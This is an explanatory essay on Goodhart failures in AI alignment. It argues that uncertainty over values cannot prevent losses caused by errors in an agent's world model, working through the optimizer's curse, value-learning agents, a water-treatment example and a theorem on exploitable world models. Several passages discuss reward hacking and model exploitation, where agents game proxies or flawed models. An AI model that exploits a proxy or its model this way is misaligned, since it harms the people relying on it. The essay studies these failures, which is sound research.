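# Goodhart failures caused by errors in an agent's world model, and why uncertainty over values does not prevent them

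## Why is uncertainty over values supposed to prevent Goodhart failures?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people actually want, apply the idea to any agent that pursues a proxy for a goal so hard that the goal itself suffers. One proposed remedy is to replace the agent's single target with many candidate accounts of what people value. The agent assigns a probability to each account and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. The case for this remedy is good and mostly mathematical. But the remedy also requires the agent to predict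 the effects of its actions correctly, and that requirement has received much less attention.

### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measurable or specified quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want. Schools track test scores because education is hard to measure. In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the further examples of step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. A Goodhart failure is a loss of true value that occurs because optimization selects options where the proxy and the true goal diverge.

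Neth gives an example in which two things matter, happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The best reachable point is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Now suppose the proxy measures only happiness. An optimizer that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 gives up all the beauty to increase happiness, ending near x = 4.25 and y = 0. This raises the proxy from 3 to 4.25 but lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25.

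Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four causes of such losses and illustrates each with the correlation between height and skill at basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later made the taxonomy more formal. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for error in the score, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is much shorter. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur in conditions unlike those in which the proxy and goal were correlated. For example, the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not change the goal. If height is the goal and skill the proxy, someone who notices that good players are tall will not grow taller by practising basketball. Adversarial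 Goodhart requires a second party who knows the proxy and games it, such as a player who lies about his height to a team that selects for it.

The idea of using uncertainty as a cure comes from the regressional kind, which has a tidy statistical theory.

### The optimizer's curse and its correction

Suppose a firm estimates the value of several investments and buys the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero over many repetitions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the firm should still expect its chosen investment to be worth less than estimated, because the option with the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be one whose error was positive. If all the options are truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54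 with ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-line proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the truly best option.

- The overestimate of i is its estimate minus its true value. Since j is truly at least as good as i, this is no smaller than the estimate of i minus the true value of j.
- Since i has the highest estimate, that difference is no smaller than the estimate of j minus the true value of j.
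- The last quantity averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. So the average overestimate of i is zero or more.

The expected disappointment depends on how far apart the options' true values are and whether their errors are shared. When the true values are far apart, noise seldom changes which option ranks first. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54, correcting the 0.22 in their original article. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it is 0.07. Shared errors also matter less. If the estimates for an oil field's development plans all rely on the same guess about the amount of oil, a bad guess shifts all the estimates together and gives no plan an undeserved lead.

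In a larger example of the curse, 100 options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each option's estimate adds independent noise, also with standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The true value of the option with that estimate averages about 1.77, half of what the decision maker expects.

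Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It begins with a prior, which is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing the evidence at hand; here the prior is simply the distribution of true values. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each noisy estimate. When both are normal and the prior mean is zero, the result is a plain multiplication:

corrected estimate = estimate × s² / (s² + n²)

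where s is the standard deviation of the true values and n that of the noise. With s = n = 1 the factor is one half. The top estimate shrinks from 3.55 to 1.77, which is what the option delivers on average, and the disappointment is gone.

Halving every estimate doesn't change their order, so the decision maker still chooses the same option. Andrew Gelman emphasizes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast, and that the choice itself may be sensible. For the same reason, *Goodhart Taxonomy* ranks regressional Goodhart as the most benign of the four types.

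The choice does change when some estimates are noisier than others. If the noise has three times the spread of the true values, the factor falls to one tenth, and an estimate of 8 shrinks to 0.8. A less noisy estimate of 3 that shrinks to 1.5 then ranks higher. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) introduced the result to people worried about AI risk, and a reader's comment under it gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60, though each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins. Anyone who knows how unreliable those nine labels are will choose the box labelled 50.

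The correction works because the corrected estimates are unbiased given the raw estimates, which the decision maker knows when choosing. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the decision maker does not know. However, the correction requires someone to supply s, n and the shape of both distributions, and Ben-Haim reasonably asks where those would come from.

### From noisy estimates to unknown values

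A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will produce, so it relies on a world model, which consists of its beliefs about which outcomes follow from which actions and about how its observations come about. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities in the world model. In the textbook theory, the agent has one utility function and takes the action with the highest expected utility. If that function is a flawed proxy, a capable agent will find actions that have high expected utility because of the flaws.

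Daniel Dewey proposed an alternative in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He was objecting to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward signal, on the ground that maximizing reward is not a human goal and the two will often conflict. His "value learners" start with no fixed goal. The LessWrong entry *Value learning* quotes the core of the proposal: the designer provides "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability distribution over them. Each function in the pool is a value hypothesis, and the probabilities that the agent gives them before it sees any evidence are its value prior. In simplified form the agent's rule is:

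choose the action a that maximizes Σ_u P(u) · Σ_o P(o | a) · u(o)

For each value hypothesis u, the formula multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by its probability given the action a, and adds up the results. This gives the ordinary expected utility of a if u were the right utility function. The formula then weights each of these totals by P(u) and adds them up. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that in Dewey's own version, the agent considers whole future histories of actions and observations, and weights the utility functions by the probabilities they would have at the end of each history, so the calculation takes into account what the agent would learn along the way.

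Neth's happiness-and-beauty case, extended to an uncertain agent, shows how the rule can help. Suppose the agent has two value hypotheses, one on which only happiness counts (u = x) and the true one, on which both happiness and beauty count (u = x + y). If it is certain of the first, it ends with a true value of 4.25, as before. If it puts 10 percent on the second, it maximizes x + 0.1y under the rule, and the true value is about 5.05. At 50 percent the true value is 6.47, out of a possible 6.64. The improvement comes from no longer treating beauty as worthless, even though the agent has learned nothing about which hypothesis is right. Each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, so even a small weight on beauty leads the agent to keep some of it. If the rate of exchange between the two were fixed, the agent would again put everything into happiness.

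Stuart Armstrong (2019) argued most directly that this line of thought defeats Goodhart's law, in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. He begins with a difference between an AI system and an employee. A company that pays its manager by share price does so because it cannot easily check whether the manager is building a good business, and a more complicated contract would only give the manager more room to misbehave. An AI system has no private goal for the proxy to hold in check, because the specified goal is its goal. The designers can therefore give it their best guess at the right goal, together with everything they know about how that guess may be wrong.

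Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid that loses one point for each turn until it reaches a flag. With no other instruction, it runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a penalty of 100 for hitting babies, and the robot avoids the baby but drives through some vases, which people also care about. This is the "closest unblocked strategy" of the title. When designers forbid one thing, the agent does the nearest thing they haven't forbidden. Armstrong proposes treating the baby as one example of a thing worth protecting. From labelled examples, the robot estimates that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of a baby's value. Each unfamiliar object then carries an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.67 points, and the best route takes nine turns and crosses two such objects, for an expected total of −12.33. If people valued one object in three, the expected penalty per object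 would double, and the robot would take a longer route that crosses only one.

Armstrong also argues that a robot can correct for designers who are overconfident about values. Suppose the true share is one in three, and the designers first say one in twelve, then one in nine after some breakages, and finally one in six because people keep telling them they guess too low. The robot can infer that they still guess too low, and go straight to one in three. If designers account for all their uncertainty well, directly or through the agent's own inferences, then "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

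That last claim is stronger than the post supports, and Armstrong said in the comments that the final part of the post was more aspiration than method. Wei Dai worried in a comment that an agent left permanently unsure of its goal would waste enormous resources on things people might value but do not. Armstrong was willing to accept that waste because he thought a known loss was better than the likely failure of maximizing the wrong function. He wanted an agent that did not behave too badly and whose uncertainty was wide enough to include a decent utility function.

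### Why correct beliefs rule out disappointment

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, wrote out the general result in its *AISC team report*. The proof applies the shrinkage argument to values instead of investments.

Write v(a) for the true value of action a, and e for the evidence the agent sees; in the team's setting the evidence is a proxy utility function. For each action the agent works out m(e, a), the average of v(a) given e, and it takes the action a* for which this is highest. Then, averaging over everything that e and v might be:

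E[ m(e, a*) ] = E[ E[ v(a*) | e ] ] = E[ v(a*) ]

The left side is the average value the agent expects from its chosen action, and the right side is the average value it gets. The first equality follows from the definition of m. It holds even though the agent chooses the action, because a* depends only on e. Once the evidence is fixed, so is the action, and the agent's estimate for that action is the average of its true value over the cases where that evidence occurs. The second equality is the rule that an average of conditional averages is the overall average. An agent that maximizes the proxy directly has no such guarantee. Under mild conditions, the proxy score of the action it chooses will exceed the true value on average, even if the proxy is unbiased for each action considered separately.

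The same set-up also implies that no other rule using the same evidence can do better on average, because for each possible e, the agent takes the action with the highest average true value given e. A particular choice may still turn out badly, but there is no systematic gap between the value the agent expects and the value it gets, so stronger optimization has no such gap to widen.

The agent can also act very differently from a proxy maximizer. The AISC team simulated cases in which the size of the error varied at random from action to action, so a very high proxy score mostly reflected a very large error. Expected true value was highest at modest scores and fell back to the prior mean at extreme ones. An agent that knows this avoids the top-scoring actions even without being instructed to be cautious.

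All of this assumes that the agent has the right probabilities. The team defined these as beliefs reached by Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior, taking into account everything the agent knows. It doubted that a real agent could have such beliefs.

### Knowing only that Goodhart's law holds

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski states the general argument that once people have expressed their uncertainty as probabilities over utility functions, maximizing expected value is the best they can do with what they know, because any other rule ignores some of that knowledge. He then disputes this argument because the agent's hypotheses may not include the truth.

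In this form, the argument is hard to refute with an example. Anyone who can predict how the agent will go wrong knows something the agent doesn't, and the obvious fix is to tell the agent. If designers know that an easily gamed measure becomes worthless at extreme values, they should include that in the agent's prior. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers the extreme case, asking what an agent should do if all it knows about its proxy is that Goodhart's law applies to it.

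Let V be the proxy, U the true utility function, and W = U − V the difference. The agent knows V and has a probability distribution over W. Suppose first that it knows only that the proxy might be wrong. Then any W is as likely as −W, so the possible errors cancel and the expected value of V + W is V. The agent therefore maximizes the proxy, as it would if it were certain the proxy was correct.

People who worry about Goodhart's law believe more than that, however. Armstrong's example is a nail factory in which U counts real nails and V counts straight pieces of metal. An agent that gains control of ever more of the world's metal will send V up while U collapses. The opposite error would mean that the true goal was twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which is nobody's goal. So the errors are not symmetric. Write π₀ for some default policy and π_V for the policy that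 maximizes the proxy. The belief that maximizing the proxy does harm is then the belief that U is expected to be higher under π₀ than under π_V. Substituting V + W for U and rearranging gives:

E[W | π₀] − E[W | π_V] > E[V | π_V] − E[V | π₀]

The right side is how much the proxy gains from being maximized, and it cannot be negative. The condition rules out at least half of the possible errors, because if some W satisfies it, −W does not. The remaining errors no longer cancel out. Their average is some W′, so the agent should now maximize V + W′, which generally differs from the proxy. The right side is larger for more capable agents, so the condition excludes more errors, and the correction is strongest for the agents that would do the most damage without it.

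A reader's comment under the post points out that, without some knowledge of how W behaves, an agent that learns π_V is bad learns nothing about other policies that also score highly on the proxy. Suppose a default policy scores 0 on V, the maximizer scores 10, and a policy similar to the maximizer scores 9. The agent thinks the error at each is independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If it learns that the default is truly better than the maximizer, the default's expected true value rises to 6.6 and the maximizer's falls to 3.4. The similar policy's stays at 9, so the agent picks that policy, which may be just as bad as the maximizer. Armstrong agreed that this one fact would not be enough to find a good U, and proposed adding more. Telling the agent that similar policies tend to have similar errors would be a start.

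### The term that the argument takes as given

In each of these cases, the agent is uncertain about how good things are. Armstrong's robot is unsure whether an object matters to anyone, but it is certain which objects its route will crush. The nail factory's agent can tell how each policy will affect the world's supply of metal. This is harder to see in the AISC proof, because v there is a function of actions. The value of an action depends on both its consequences and how much people like them, so an agent with correct beliefs about v already has correct beliefs about consequences.

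Dewey's rule has separate terms for the agent's values and its world model. P(u) spreads the agent's confidence over many value hypotheses, and designers can make it as broad as they like. P(o | a) is a single distribution that comes from the world model. Every value hypothesis in the sum uses this same distribution, and proponents of the argument take it as given.

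## Why does uncertainty over values leave errors in prediction in place?

An agent that is unsure what people value makes the same choices as an agent that is certain of one utility function, the average of its value hypotheses. Averaging does not change the agent's world model, so if the agent wrongly predicts that an action is safe, it takes the action just as readily as it would if it knew people's values exactly.

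### The average utility function

Every value hypothesis in Dewey's rule uses the same predictions, so the two sums can change places:

Σ_u P(u) · Σ_o P(o | a) · u(o) = Σ_o P(o | a) · ū(o), where ū(o) = Σ_u P(u) · u(o)

Here ū(o) is the average utility of outcome o across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It doesn't depend on the action, so the agent can compute it once, discard the separate hypotheses and maximize the expected value of ū. In the happiness-and-beauty case, for example, the agent that assigned 10 percent probability to the true hypothesis maximized x + 0.1y.

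The swap relies on two conditions. What people value must be independent of the facts that determine the outcome, because otherwise the weights P(u) would differ between outcomes. The agent must also have nothing more to learn about values, since an agent that expects to learn more may wait or ask before committing to an action. A similar result holds without these conditions. In Dewey's version, where the weights P(u | h) depend on the whole history h, averaging gives Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h). This is still a single function, but of histories instead of outcomes, and the agent still weights it by the probabilities in its world model.

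Averaging also requires a common scale, because doubling every number in one hypothesis would double its influence without changing its ranking of actions. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* addresses this problem, but its procedure also starts from a fixed distribution over utility functions and ends with a single class of equivalent utility functions.

The collapse holds for long plans too. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved it for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice. In their version each state of the world carries a reward, and each action moves the world from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value is:

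value of policy = Σ_s (expected number of visits to s) · R(s)

where R(s) is the reward in state s and later visits count for less. The visit counts depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, and the rewards don't enter into them. Averaging a policy's value over many reward functions therefore gives the same number as using the average reward function, and the best policy for the average reward is the best policy under the whole distribution. The proof takes the transition probabilities as known. There is no equally simple shortcut for an agent that is unsure of those probabilities, because, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out, a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition model.

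*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the theorem to a robot that first watches a person and then acts alone. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. When the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. It then acts as though it were certain that θ is 1/6 and makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. The set-up supplies one set of transition probabilities, which the person and robot share.

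### Splitting the loss

To see what a better value prior can fix, compare three actions. Let a* be the action that is truly best, given the real probabilities and the correct utility function. Let b be the action that an agent with the correct utility function would choose using the flawed world model. Let c be the action that the actual agent chooses, using ū and the same flawed model. If V is true expected value, then:

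V(a*) − V(c) = [V(a*) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)]

The left side is the agent's total loss. V(a*) − V(b) is the prediction loss, and V(b) − V(c) is the value loss. The value prior affects only c in this formula, so the prediction loss stays the same whether designers broaden the prior, sharpen it or put all its weight on the truth.

In the happiness-and-beauty case, the agent knew exactly what it could produce, so the prediction loss was zero. The value loss was 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39, and assigning 50 percent probability to the true hypothesis cut it to 0.17. Uncertainty over values works as its proponents promise in cases like this, where the agent's only error is about values.

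The prediction loss is always at least zero, because no action is better than a*. The value loss can be negative if mistaken values happen to steer the agent away from an action that its world model overrates.

### A water agency's decision

Suppose a water agency lets an agent choose whether to keep the status quo (outcome M) or use a new treatment. The treatment leads to either plentiful clean water (G) or a poisoned supply (X). The agent has two hypotheses about values, which differ only in how good G is.

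| Outcome | Utility under u1 | Utility under u2 | Chance with the treatment, in the agent's model | True chance with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 8 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| X | −100 | −100 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The agent calculates that the treatment has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89 under u1 and 7.892 under u2. Any mixture of the two hypotheses gives a figure between these, which exceeds 6, so the agent uses the treatment whatever its prior over values. With the true probabilities, the treatment's expected utility is −12 under u1 and −13.6 under u2.

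If u1 is correct, the prediction loss is 6 − (−12) = 18 and the value loss is zero. An agent that was certain of u1 would have made the same choice, expected 9.89 and received −12 on average. The AISC team's proof that a Bayesian agent is not disappointed on average doesn't apply here, because it assumes correct beliefs.

Asking people what they value would not correct the agent's mistake. They would tell it that poisoning the supply is terrible, which both hypotheses already include, and whether G is worth 8 or 10, which is all the agent is unsure of. That answer would affect its choice only if it put the chance of poisoning between about 1.9 and 3.6 percent, where the treatment scores higher under u1 and the status quo scores higher under u2. At the agent's estimate of 0.1 percent, the treatment scores higher under both hypotheses, although at the true 20 percent it scores lower under both.

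*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under quite general conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind. Refinement helps them because it leads them to a better choice. The water agent would gain nothing by settling its open question, because neither answer would change what it does.

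Asking about the facts would help the agent. Suppose someone offers it a perfect test that shows in advance whether the treatment will poison the supply. A positive result would save it 106 points, the difference between M and X. The agent puts the probability of that result at 0.001, so it values the test at 0.106 points. The true probability is 0.2, so the test is worth 0.2 × 106 = 21.2 points. If taking the test means losing one point, the agent turns it down, because the same error that makes the test necessary also makes the agent undervalue it.

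### When values make up for a bad prediction

A value hypothesis can protect the agent by accident. Suppose the designers add u3, which agrees with u1 except that it gives X a utility of −10,000. The treatment scores −0.01 under u3. If the agent assigns more than about 39 percent probability to u3 and the rest to u1, it keeps the status quo. If u1 is correct, the value loss is −18, which exactly cancels the prediction loss.

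This protection is fragile because the agent multiplies the larger penalty by the same mistaken probability. If it had put the chance of poisoning at one in 100,000, the treatment would score 9.90 even under u3, and the agent would use it.

A penalty on unfamiliar actions is more robust to errors in prediction. The agent knows for certain that it has never used the treatment, so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on its estimate of the danger. With u1's other numbers, an average penalty of more than 4 points keeps the agent at the status quo however safe it thinks the treatment is. The same penalty would also rule out a treatment that really was safe. Armstrong's robot has a similar expected penalty for hitting unfamiliar objects, but that penalty reflects the chance that people care about the object, and hardly anyone cares about old water treatments for their own sake.

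The other exception is a utility function defined directly on actions. In *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, the competing valuations assign numbers to options, which might be policy measures or income distributions. The paper leaves open whether options contain empirical risk. One hypothesis of this kind could give "use the treatment" a value of −12 that already accounts for the chance of poisoning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the extreme case, in which rewards and policies depend on actions but not on the state of the world. Each policy then has the same value under every transition model, so errors in the model do no harm.

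But the −12 has to come from someone who knows that the treatment poisons the supply one time in five. Asking people how they feel about the treatment would only replace the agent's predictions with theirs. Ramachandran and Amir attached rewards to states partly because problems of this kind usually provide little information about the value of actions.

The standard argument, that designers should spread the value prior over the things people might want, provides neither form of protection. A penalty for novelty looks like a value, but designers usually add it because they are worried about the predictions. To fill in the right numbers for actions, a designer must already have predicted what those actions will do. Both measures can be sensible, but they require knowledge or suspicion about the world model, which a broad prior over values doesn't supply.

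### Every failure as a mistaken causal diagram

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, comes from work at the research organization Convergence Analysis. It takes preferences as given and attributes every Goodhart failure to false beliefs about causes. In its diagram, an intervention affects a target, and the target affects a measurement. The agent controls the intervention, cares about the target and sees the measurement. A Goodhart failure occurs when the target changes less favourably than the agent expected and, on learning this, the agent sees that it should have intervened differently. An agent that knew all the relevant facts about the three variables could in principle work out the best intervention, so expected utility maximization can go wrong only through ignorance or a shortage of computation.

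The typology has three classes, based on which aspect of the diagram is wrong. An error in any of these classes could produce the water agent's figure of 0.001.

| Class | What the agent gets wrong | Example from the post | How it could happen at the water agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which variables affect which | Drugs that target amyloid plaques, which may be only a symptom of Alzheimer's disease | The model omits the treatment's effect on lead pipes |
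| Function | How one variable depends on another | Advice to keep small children away from allergens, which had the opposite of the intended effect | The model has corrosion rising steadily with the dose, when it jumps past a threshold |
| Randomness | How the chance factors are distributed | Treating very severe accidents as rarer than they are | The model underrates how often the source water is acidic |

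Errors about randomness are sometimes harmless. If chance adds the same noise to the target whatever the agent does, a wrong estimate of the noise makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change which option the agent chooses. The water agent's error is more serious because it affects only one of the two options, so it can change the choice.

The typology also classifies mistakes by how they arose. The agent may have learned a wrong diagram, or the world may have changed since the agent learned it. The diagram may also have been adequate until the agent acted and its action had effects through channels that the diagram left out.

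Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart failure fit this scheme, some better than others. Mateusz counts causal Goodhart as an error of structure and extremal Goodhart as a special case of an error of function. In adversarial Goodhart, the environment differs between learning and acting. In regressional Goodhart, the intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the target.

Every Goodhart failure is a mistake about causes only if the designers' mistakes count as well as the agent's. The agent in Armstrong's nail factory may have a perfect causal diagram and still produce scrap metal, because its designers wrongly believed that pieces of metal would remain a good proxy for nails. At the water agency, the agent itself holds the false belief, so giving it better values does not prevent the failure.

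Manheim and Garrabrant had also written that causal Goodhart can occur without uncertainty or incorrect understanding, because the action itself changes the relationship. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Convergence would answer that a complete diagram includes the effect of windmills on wind. That seems logically right to me, but it is little help to a regulator who can't tell which effects are missing.

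### Manheim on causal mistakes

In the companion post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), David Manheim called causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding" and argued that it is harder to guard against than the regressional and extremal kinds. Those two come from optimizing too hard, so limits on optimization and regular outside checks should help. But a cautious agent with a wrong causal model can still do great harm by taking a step it believes is modest. His example is people who campaign to kill crop-eating birds, overlooking that the birds also eat other pests.

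Manheim doubted two common safeguards. One penalizes the agent for large impacts on the world. But the agent estimates its impact with the same causal model that produced the plan, so it overlooks the same side effects. If the water agent gave the poisoning ten times as much weight, the treatment's score would fall only from 9.89 to 8.99. The other safeguard has people approve or reject a plan's projected results. But they see the same projection as the agent and may know no more than it does about what is missing.

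Manheim also expected such mistakes to show up more after deployment than in testing, because test environments are usually simple and well specified. He further claimed that inferring causes is intrinsically hard to compute, but this claim is less secure. When a reader asked in what sense it was hard, Manheim pointed to a paper but said that computational complexity was not his area. Another reader thought that a good agent would recognize the risk and act conservatively where it was high. Manheim conceded that an AI might manage this by identifying areas where it does not understand the causes.

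The same discussion also includes an example of value loss. A person asks for a glass of water, and the AI, which knows about both ordinary water and heavy water, provides equal amounts of each. The harm appears months later. The AI may understand causes better than the person does, but the person specified the goal badly. A causal mistake therefore produces a bad prediction when the agent makes it, but can produce a bad proxy when the people who set the goal make it. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, study how the two kinds of error connect, and find that learning on a causal structure without taking it into account can misalign the proxy with the true goal.

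### Is it still a Goodhart failure?

Some of the literature suggests that the water agency's loss should not be called a Goodhart failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. If the agent is certain of u1 and u1 is correct, its utility function is the goal, and there seems to be no proxy. Reinforcement learning researchers use a separate term, model exploitation, for plans that do well in a model but badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the reward function is at fault, but also proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking.

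The argument for still calling these Goodhart failures is that the agent optimizes a proxy. It maximizes predicted expected utility, while people want true expected utility. Goodhart's original remark also concerned a failure of prediction. Manheim and Garrabrant note that it is closely related to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that policies based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to them.

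Even so, the term "Goodhart failure" fits some prediction errors better than others, because a Goodhart failure has to come from optimization. If the water agent has only one treatment to consider, it has arguably just made a mistake. Suppose instead that it has 100 treatments to choose from. It correctly values 99 of them at 7, but scores the last at 9.89 when it is really worth −12. Picking a treatment at random would yield 6.81 on average. The agent picks the one with the highest score, which poisons people. "Goodhart failure" is a fair description here because the search for the best option causes the harm.

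## What happens when an agent plans inside an imperfect world model?

A reinforcement learning agent can look for a good policy by trying actions in the real environment, but real trials are slow, and a robot's mistakes can break things. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns a model that predicts what its actions will do, and runs many of its trials in that model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways to use such a model. An agent can compare candidate plans in the model just before it acts. It can practise in the model and later act without it, keeping any bad behaviour it learned there. Developers can also use the model to test a policy before they deploy it.

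If designers give the agent the correct reward function, the value loss is zero. If the agent also finds the best plan that its model offers, any remaining loss is prediction loss, which comes from errors in the model's predictions. A 2026 theorem shows that almost every imperfect model ranks some policies in the wrong order. In experiments, the resulting harm is sometimes large, and it can grow as the agent searches harder for a good plan.

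### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in terms of how a model ranks policies. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true transition probabilities T, and let J_M(π) be the total that the agent's model M predicts. Both totals are discounted, so a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is less than 1. The models T and M are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

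J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π)

In other words, π is really better, but the agent's model ranks π′ higher.

The main theorem is that any two models are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset, unless at least one model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if it predicts the same total for every policy, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of that policy.

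In the proof, if one of these small adjustments raises the true value and lowers the predicted value, then applying it to the policy, and separately applying its opposite, gives a reversed pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in the open subset, the two values always rise and fall together there. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities. Such a function's behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so the agreement extends to all policies and the models must be equivalent.

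Suppose a robot makes one delivery a day from each of two depots and can take a shortcut from either. The shortcut from depot A saves 3 minutes, and the robot's model predicts this correctly. The shortcut from depot B saves 1 minute, but the model predicts 2.

| Policy | Chance of shortcut from A | Chance of shortcut from B | Predicted saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 90% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
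| Second | 70% | 50% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Always take both | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The model ranks the first policy above the second, although the second is really better. Ruling out bad policies would not help, because the theorem also holds on the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It holds on the set of nearly deterministic policies too.

The robot in this example loses nothing by planning in its model, because always taking both shortcuts is the best policy both in the model and in reality. The model ranks the other two policies in the wrong order, but this would matter only if the robot had to choose between them, and it would then lose only 0.2 minutes. The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or affects the plan the agent chooses.

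### Short lists of policies and the link to reward hacking

Designers might try to avoid the theorem by giving the agent a short list of policies. An earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues partly supports this approach for reward functions. It shows that, on a finite list, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Such a proxy can treat unequal policies as tied, or break a tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that excludes some degenerate lists.

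The paper found no corresponding guarantee for world models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy earns a reward at every step and the third never earns one. The second earns a reward in only one of the states, so its total always falls strictly between the other two. Every possible world model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so all the models are equivalent.

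This result is less worrying than it sounds, because no model in the counterexample is exploitable either. For any finite list of policies, a model cannot reverse the order of two policies if its error about each policy's total is less than half the smallest gap between unequal totals. A short list can therefore help if the model is accurate enough to tell the policies apart.

The paper's Proposition 3 turns any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Suppose that π is really better than π′ but the model ranks π′ higher. Let F_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s of the real environment, with later times discounted. Now define a new reward function:

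R′ = F_π′ − F_π

It pays for whatever π′ does more often than π, and charges for whatever π′ does less often. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so the value of π′ under R′ exceeds that of π by:

Σ (F_π′ − F_π)²

This is positive because the two policies have different visit counts. The original reward function ranks π first and R′ ranks π′ first, which is reward hacking.

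The converse is false. If one reward function gives reward only for pressing a left button and another only for pressing a right button, they rank always pressing left and always pressing right in opposite orders. No error about transitions could cause this difference, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state.

The proof of Proposition 3 constructs R′ from a reversal already found, and the agent never uses R′, so the proposition does not imply that a remedy for reward hacking would also fix the world model.

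### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines exploitation with a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if there is a pair of policies where the first has the higher value by more than ε in one model, and the second has the higher value by more than ε in the other. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. If δ is 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability in any next-state prediction.

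The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

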